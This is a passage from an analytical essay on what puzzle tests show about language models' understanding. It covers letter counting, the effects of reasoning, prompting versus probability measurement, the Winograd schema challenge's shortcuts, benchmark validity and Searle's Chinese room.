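| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 5% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33% | 0.4% | 96% |

Reasoning raised the overall score from 80.3% to 99.3%. GPT-5.4 counted the w's in "waspbewwy" correctly only when reasoning was on, and then every time. The models therefore contain spelling information that they can't easily use in a quick answer. The test has only five questions, though. Memorisation doesn't explain the scores well, because with reasoning off, the models got "raspberry" right 82% of the time and the invented "baspbebbby" right 89% of the time.

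*Counting on Thinking* (2026) tested whether seven models could tell which of two letters appeared more often in a sequence. Without reasoning, the models did little better than guessing in most conditions, and their answers depended mostly on the last few letters. With reasoning, they gave nearly equal weight to every position.

Spelling everything out takes many tokens. In one *SubTokenTest* task (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026), a model has to reconstruct a text from a record of keystrokes. GPT-4 never succeeded and GPT-5 always did, but GPT-5 used about 1,000 tokens per problem on the keystroke tasks, compared with 22 for GPT-4. Reasoning also doesn't solve every problem of this kind. In the tests by Larni and colleagues, with four examples in the prompt, Qwen 3.6 27B's score for recognising palindromes fell from 95% to 89% when it reasoned. None of the models in that study, which included no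 large commercial ones, could reliably copy out the text between two numbered character positions in a document of a few hundred words, and the best succeeded 7% of the time.

Giving a model information about spelling helps with some tasks but not others. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) adds this information to the numbers that represent each token. The models counted letters better, but when asked to reverse a word they still wrote it forwards. Anagrams and the reversals in cryptic clues require a model to rearrange letters as well as know them.

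### Several conditions, one answer

A vague sense of the topic is often enough to answer an ordinary question. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and a solver that can rule out two options is right half the time. Partial understanding is usually not enough to solve a puzzle. In the LIMA clue, for example, Rome fits the definition but not the wordplay. If a puzzle has two unrelated conditions and one candidate in ten meets each, only one in a hundred meets both.

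Each added step in a puzzle gives the solver another chance to go wrong. An added condition does too, but it also gives the solver a way to notice a mistake. In the Dutch puzzles, for example, the third clue rules out answers that fit only the other two. The solver benefits from this only if it can check an answer and try again.

### Generalisation or just difficulty

Of these features, only the misleading answer directly tests generalisation, because the rule and a surface pattern lead to different responses, as they do in a matched pair. Even then, a model can use both. For example, o1 scored 47% on the least probable ciphers, so it was evidently applying the rule some of the time, since guessing would not decode an improbable message.

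Errors compound over the steps of a puzzle, so long puzzles are harder for any solver, whatever method it uses. A model that applies the right rule correctly on 97% of clues fails most 30-clue grids, and so does one that relies on a pattern that happens to work on 97% of them. Long puzzles therefore reveal small weaknesses that a one-step question would miss, but not their cause. Sinha and colleagues argue that researchers have often taken models' mistakes in carrying out a plan as evidence that they can't reason.

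Tokenisation mostly adds a difficulty separate from the ability being tested. A model without access to the letters of "undeclared" may still have learned how anagrams work. Tokenisation becomes relevant to generalisation when researchers compare familiar words with new ones. Rozner and colleagues did this and found that T5 could unscramble words it had trained on but few others.

When a puzzle's answer must meet several conditions, lucky guesses and loose associations are much less likely to succeed, so a correct answer is better evidence that the solver worked through the puzzle. But having several conditions does little to explain why a solver got the answer wrong.

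### Search and false cues

Reasoning before answering helps most when the solver has to search for an answer and can recognise it once found. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gained a lot from it on the radio puzzles, as did GPT-5.6 Sol on the Dutch ones. Reasoning also improves letter counting, as it does long sums, because the model can write down intermediate results instead of producing the answer in one go.

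The gains are less reliable when there are false cues. Reasoning models usually did better than other models on altered logic puzzles, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was an exception, and results on the car wash question were mixed. DeepSeek R1 accepted more false puns than GPT-4o did.

A likely explanation is that the solver of a search puzzle can see when an attempt has failed. If a word has seven letters and the clue requires eight, the solver has a reason to keep looking. But a false cue suggests an answer that seems right, so the solver may never look for another, and it can use its extra steps to justify the first one.

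A remembered answer can even interfere with a correct result the model has just worked out. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) reproduces a model's reasoning about the number of r's in "strawberry". The model spelled the word, found r's in positions 3, 8 and 9, and then wrote, "But I must be wrong because I remember strawberry having two Rs". It checked the spelling again and eventually answered three. More reasoning overcame the false memory here, but in the *ReverseMath* example the model returned to the wrong answer in its last step.

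There is less evidence on false cues than on search, and it is older. Fascendini and colleagues tested only quick answers, and the direct comparisons on altered logic puzzles used models from 2024 and 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 may check a familiar answer against the question much more consistently. Running the 30 pairs of riddles on one model with reasoning on and off would show how much of the gap remains.

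## What a solved or failed puzzle says about language understanding

A model can fail a puzzle without lacking the language ability the puzzle is meant to test, because the puzzle may also require something else, such as spelling or a particular answer format. A model can also solve a puzzle without understanding the language in it, by using a shortcut that the puzzle's author overlooked.

### Asking a model or measuring it

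Researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it a question or by directly reading the probabilities it assigns to words. Hu and Levy (2023) compared the two methods in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. For a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet", the direct method checks whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" as the next word. The other method puts the same words in a prompt and asks which word is most likely to come next. Besides predicting the word, the model then also has to interpret the question and report its prediction.

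Hu and Levy tested three small Flan-T5 models and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The models predicted the last word of 606 short texts and chose between a plausible and an implausible ending in 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". They also judged the grammar of 735 pairs like "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", first one sentence at a time and then side by side. Measuring the probabilities the models assigned to the text nearly always gave better results than asking them questions. When asked questions, the models did better if they saw both sentences together.

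One exception was in Chinese. On pairs of sentences, GPT-3.5 was right about 80% of the time when asked to compare them and about 60% when judged by the probabilities it assigned them. Hu and Levy suggest that the extra Chinese text in the prompt may have helped a model built mainly for English.

They conclude that a wrong answer to a question about grammar can't establish that a model lacks the rule. In their view, answers to prompts are performance, and the natural place to look for competence is the probabilities a model assigns. The linguist Roni Katzir disagrees, arguing that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence because extra time and resources, which help people recover from errors, don't help a model. That was a reasonable description of 2023 models, but reasoning models do gain from extra time, as their scores on the radio puzzles and the Dutch puzzles show.

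### Smaller models lose more

Psychologists have the same problem with young children, who may fail a test because they misunderstood the question. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether demands beyond the ability being tested hurt weaker models more than stronger ones. They distinguish these demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, while putting the same sums in a story adds a reading demand.

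They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four abilities, each in two formats.

| Ability | Format with more demands | Format with fewer demands |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a pattern of digits | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Resisting an intuitive wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the intuitive answer |
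| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask for the word | Measure the word's probability |
| Recognising the grammatical sentence | Ask which one it is | Compare the sentences' probabilities |

For three of the abilities, they calculated the gap between formats from the model's accuracy in each:

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is the accuracy in the format with fewer demands and p₂ is the accuracy in the other. A model that scored 80% and 60% would have a gap of about 0.98. For word prediction, they compared the log probabilities of the correct word instead.

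The gap generally shrank as the models got larger. This effect was statistically significant for every ability except resisting intuitive answers, though only barely for grammar. In one item testing resistance to intuitive answers, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the question is what the coat costs. The answer is $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. The larger models strongly preferred the intuitive answer, so size didn't bring the usual improvement. The Pythia family was another exception, with much the same gap at every size.

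Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten stages of its training. On the two abilities they tested this way, progress showed up earlier in the format with fewer demands. A low score from a small or lightly trained model is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. This matters for puzzles because many studies, including RebusBench, tested only small open models.

### Why newer models complicate the comparison

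In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) repeated the comparison on 17 newer models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. He used 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in emphasis. For example, after the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd.

All 17 models did better than chance when judged by the probabilities they gave the two sentences. When asked to choose between the sentences, the small models did worse than they had by probability, as in the earlier studies, but some of the larger models did much better. Gemma 4 31B reached 95.3%, the best result in the study.

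Pasternak attributes this to how rarely models write capitals or bold type for emphasis without a reason in the preceding text. Both sentences are therefore unlikely, so their probabilities are a poor guide to which one fits. To test this, he marked the emphasis with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$", which a model is even less likely to write. Accuracy fell more when measured by the probabilities than when the model chose between the sentences. So the direct method also places an auxiliary demand on the model, and can underestimate it when the sentences are unusual in style.

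It isn't obvious what the direct method measures, even when it works well. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) points out that a higher probability may show that a sentence is more likely, not that it is grammatical. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that models' internal states encode grammaticality separately from probability.

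A model's answers to questions may not draw on the knowledge it uses to generate text. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested whether they do and found no sign of it. Pasternak cautions that this is a null result. He suggests that questioning a model and measuring the probabilities it assigns to text may test different sides of the same ability, roughly like speaking and understanding in people. Puzzle studies of commercial models have mostly had to rely on written answers because companies restrict access to the probabilities.

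### Different from people, or just unreliable

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance unevenly. Researchers are quick to suspect that a model succeeded without the ability being tested, but seldom consider that a model may have failed despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf call this omission "auxiliary oversight".

Millière and Rathkopf also describe "mechanistic chauvinism", a bias that leads people to dismiss a model's competence because its method differs from a person's. Suppose a network learns a procedure for addition that differs from the one taught at school but works for any two numbers. They would call the network competent, because they judge a method by whether it is general and flexible. One could object that human thought is the right standard, since people are the only undisputed example of thinking in language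 and models learned from human text. They reply that human abilities are a good place to start looking, but that resemblance to them shouldn't be a condition of competence.

This standard rules out one way of dismissing models, but it also gives critics a good argument. If competence has to be general, an ability that disappears when someone changes a few words doesn't count as competence. Someone who can work out how many sisters Alice's brother has only for certain numbers of sisters hasn't understood the problem.

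Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute of this kind about analogies between strings of letters. For example, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO becomes MNQ, because the last letter moves two places. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on these puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then put the alphabet in a new order, found that the models' scores fell, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which models did badly without a tool. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page.

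To settle such a dispute, researchers have to find out whether the change made the puzzle more demanding. Reordering the alphabet apparently did, so the lower scores are hard to interpret without a separate test of counting. Changing the numbers in Alice's family added almost no difficulty, so that failure is much better evidence of a missing ability. Failures on many of the altered riddles are also better evidence, because those riddles are easier than the originals for anyone who reads them carefully.

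### The Winograd schema challenge

The best-known case of a solved language puzzle that later disappointed its inventors is the Winograd schema challenge. Hector Levesque proposed it in 2011, and he, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern published a fuller version in 2012. They intended it as a better test of understanding than Alan Turing's, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, tell its history. This is its most famous item:

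"The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large."

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" must be the trophy, since an object may not fit in a container because the object is too large or because the container is too small. If "small" replaces "large", "it" must be the suitcase. The two sentences differ by only that word, so a rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets one right and the other wrong.

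The rules excluded sentences that a program could solve by association. For example, they ruled out "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. These rules made good items hard to write, and Davis wrote about three an hour.

People get about 95% of the items right. In a 2016 contest, the best of six programs scored 58% on a set of related pronoun problems, where guessing would get about half right. By November 2019, a fine-tuned language model had scored 90.1% on the standard set of 273 sentences.

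### The shortcuts

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) retrained that model, a version of RoBERTa, and tested how it reached its answers. It had learned the task from WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar sentences written by paid online workers. They scored it on single sentences and on twin pairs, where it had to get both sentences right. They also removed parts of each sentence that a solver should need. Without its nouns, the trophy sentence became "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and a shorter version kept only "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase.

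| What the model received | Single sentences right | Both twins right |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 90% | 79% |
| The sentence without the two nouns | 61% | 40% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 65% | 34% |
| Expected from guessing | 50% | 25% |

The first row covers 272 sentences in 136 pairs. These scores correspond to 28 wrong sentences and 28 failed pairs, so each failed pair had exactly one mistake. Since the twin sentences have different answers, the model must have chosen the same noun for both sentences in each failed pair. Changing the crucial word therefore made no difference to its answer in about a fifth of the pairs.

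The model also did better than chance on the incomplete sentences, which Elazar and colleagues take as a sign of unintended clues. They expected people to find these versions unsolvable, but didn't test this. Someone choosing between a trophy and a suitcase could probably guess which was too large to fit into the other, so some of the 40% may reflect sensible inference. Even if all of it came from unintended clues, it would account for only about half of the pairs the model solved in full.

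Other shortcuts came from the wording and the training data:

- Another group of researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by association. One describes a tree that crashes through a roof, and asks what the speaker has to get "repaired". Roofs are repaired more often than trees. Leaving these sentences out hardly changed the model's score, though.
- The trophy sentence is on many web pages. The model solved both twins even in the incomplete versions, and Elazar and colleagues suspect that it had memorised them.
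- Fine-tuning may have supplied some of the facts. One test sentence depends on knowing that steel is strong, and a WinoGrande sentence describes a steel property as harder than a wooden one.

Elazar and colleagues tested six models on a reworked version of the task to see what the models had learned before fine-tuning. The best solved 58% of the original pairs but only 21% of the WinoGrande pairs, which is below chance. They conclude that the models were guessing. That conclusion depends on the WinoGrande result, and they acknowledge that many of the WinoGrande sentences sound unnatural.

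### What the challenge failed to show

Kocijan, Davis, Morgenstern and their colleagues concluded that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, but wasn't an adequate test of common sense. The writer and cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis of this in February 2011, predicting that engineers would find clever techniques for this one type of sentence "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever".

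One of the inventors' reasons invites the suspicion that they changed their criterion for success after a machine had met it. They write that they were wrong to assume that a program would need common sense to solve the sentences just because people do. By Millière and Rathkopf's standard, a method that differs from people's is not a defect if it is general.

The evidence that the method wasn't general is more convincing. The model often ignored the crucial word, and the items covered only a small part of everyday knowledge. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that models almost always scored lower when sentences of this kind were paraphrased. Scores fell even for sentences that weren't in the training data, so memorisation can't fully explain the drop. A difference in scoring methods may have contributed.

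This is what the test showed about models from around 2020. Models have improved enormously since then, and current ones may well have the common sense that the test did not demonstrate in earlier ones.

The success on cryptic crosswords is stronger evidence than the Winograd score was, because the solver has to produce a word instead of choosing between two, and Darmok did so for thousands of newly published clues. But Hofstadter's objection to relying on one type of problem still applies. The crossword results support a claim about solving cryptic clues, and extending that claim to language in general requires other evidence.

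### Comparing models with people

Puzzles are an odd measure of language understanding, because many fluent speakers can't solve them. Non-experts failed most of the picture rebuses in one test, and people solved only about half of the Japanese children's riddles. These people understood English or Japanese, so a similar score can't show that a model doesn't. Failure is more informative on puzzles that nearly every speaker can solve, such as the original Winograd sentences.

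Solving a puzzle can also depend on knowing the culture it comes from. In one Winograd item, Bob has paid Charlie's college fees, but Charlie acts as if Bob hadn't, and the solver must decide which of them is "ungrateful". Kocijan and colleagues note that the item might work less well where college is nearly free. The rebuses about Massachusetts towns are a more extreme case. Practice also matters, and it makes a large difference to cryptic crosswords.

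Test conditions can even reverse a result. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at making verbs agree with their subjects in nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. Millière and Rathkopf report that when Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

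A fair comparison gives people and models the same instructions and examples, and comparable time. Several of the puzzle studies don't meet this standard. For example, people had unlimited time for the altered riddles, while the models gave only quick answers.

Equal time is also hard to define. A model can write far more in a minute than a person can, and a limit on tokens has no human equivalent. The most practical solution is to report models' scores at several reasoning settings and people's scores with and without a time limit.

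### What a puzzle study has to report

These cases raise the general question of construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, 32% included a comparison with people, and 53% had some evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

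Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Adapted to puzzles, and with the comparison with people added, they suggest that a study should report the following before its score supports a claim about language:

- which ability the puzzle is supposed to measure, and what that leaves out;
- how the models do on the other demands alone, such as spelling, reading the picture or following the answer format;
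- where the puzzles came from, how the researchers selected them, and whether rewording them changes the scores;
- whether the puzzles or their answers were public before the models' training ended, with results on new puzzles if possible;
- the number of puzzles and attempts, and the uncertainty in the scores;
- what kinds of mistakes the models made, and whether these involve the ability in question;
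- how people do under comparable conditions;
- how the results compare with other tests of the same ability.

Puzzle studies most often neglect the last item. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two checks from the social sciences. Convergent validity means that scores on tests of the same ability rise and fall together, and discriminant validity means that the pattern of scores distinguishes that ability from others. If cryptic crosswords and pun tests both measured a general skill with double meanings, models that did well on one should tend to do well on the other, and this link should be stronger than the link between crosswords and, say, arithmetic. The car wash question and the altered riddles may not pass the first check, because Claude Opus 4.6 did very well on one and badly on the other.

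The 2026 linguistics olympiad study meets this list's standards well because it used secret problems and shared marking schemes, although it had only five problems. It supports the claim that Claude Opus 4.8 can work out grammatical rules from a few examples about as well as a gold medallist, but it didn't test how well the model understands a conversation.

Bean and colleagues similarly consider GSM8K, a well-known problem set, a generally valid test of school mathematics. However, they want more clarity when people use it to make claims about logical reasoning.

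### Two views of understanding

Even a study that met every condition wouldn't end the argument, because people disagree about what understanding is. On one view, understanding a sentence is just a set of abilities, such as paraphrasing it, drawing conclusions from it, acting on it and noticing when it is a joke. Millière and Rathkopf's position is close to this. They want questions about a model's competence to remain open to evidence, and object to definitions that would exclude a system because it runs on silicon.

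If understanding is a set of abilities, each puzzle tests a few of them, and a model can have some without the others. Testing more of them then takes a wider range of tests. Kocijan and colleagues suggest having a system read a long document and answer open questions about it, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. They accept that such tests would be harder to mark.

The opposing view is that understanding is more than any test can show. The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument for it in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book for responding to Chinese characters. By following the rules, the person gives answers that a native speaker would accept, but doesn't understand a word of them. Searle argued that if a computer program is also just a set of rules for handling symbols, running it can't be enough for understanding,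 however good the answers are. A common reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the system as a whole might understand. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book and still not understand Chinese.

For someone who accepts Searle's argument, completing a crossword or failing a riddle is not evidence about whether a model understands language. Critics object that behaviour is also all we have when we judge whether other people understand. A defender can reply that we also know other people are built like us and learned language as we did, and that neither is true of a model.

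An intermediate position is also possible. A large enough table of stored answers could pass any fixed test, so even someone who thinks of understanding as a set of abilities has reason to care how a system produces its answers. Millière and Rathkopf recommend combining behavioural tests with studies of the mechanisms inside models. Such studies could show whether a model uses a general method or a collection of special cases, but they wouldn't satisfy Searle, whose argument applies however general the rule book is.
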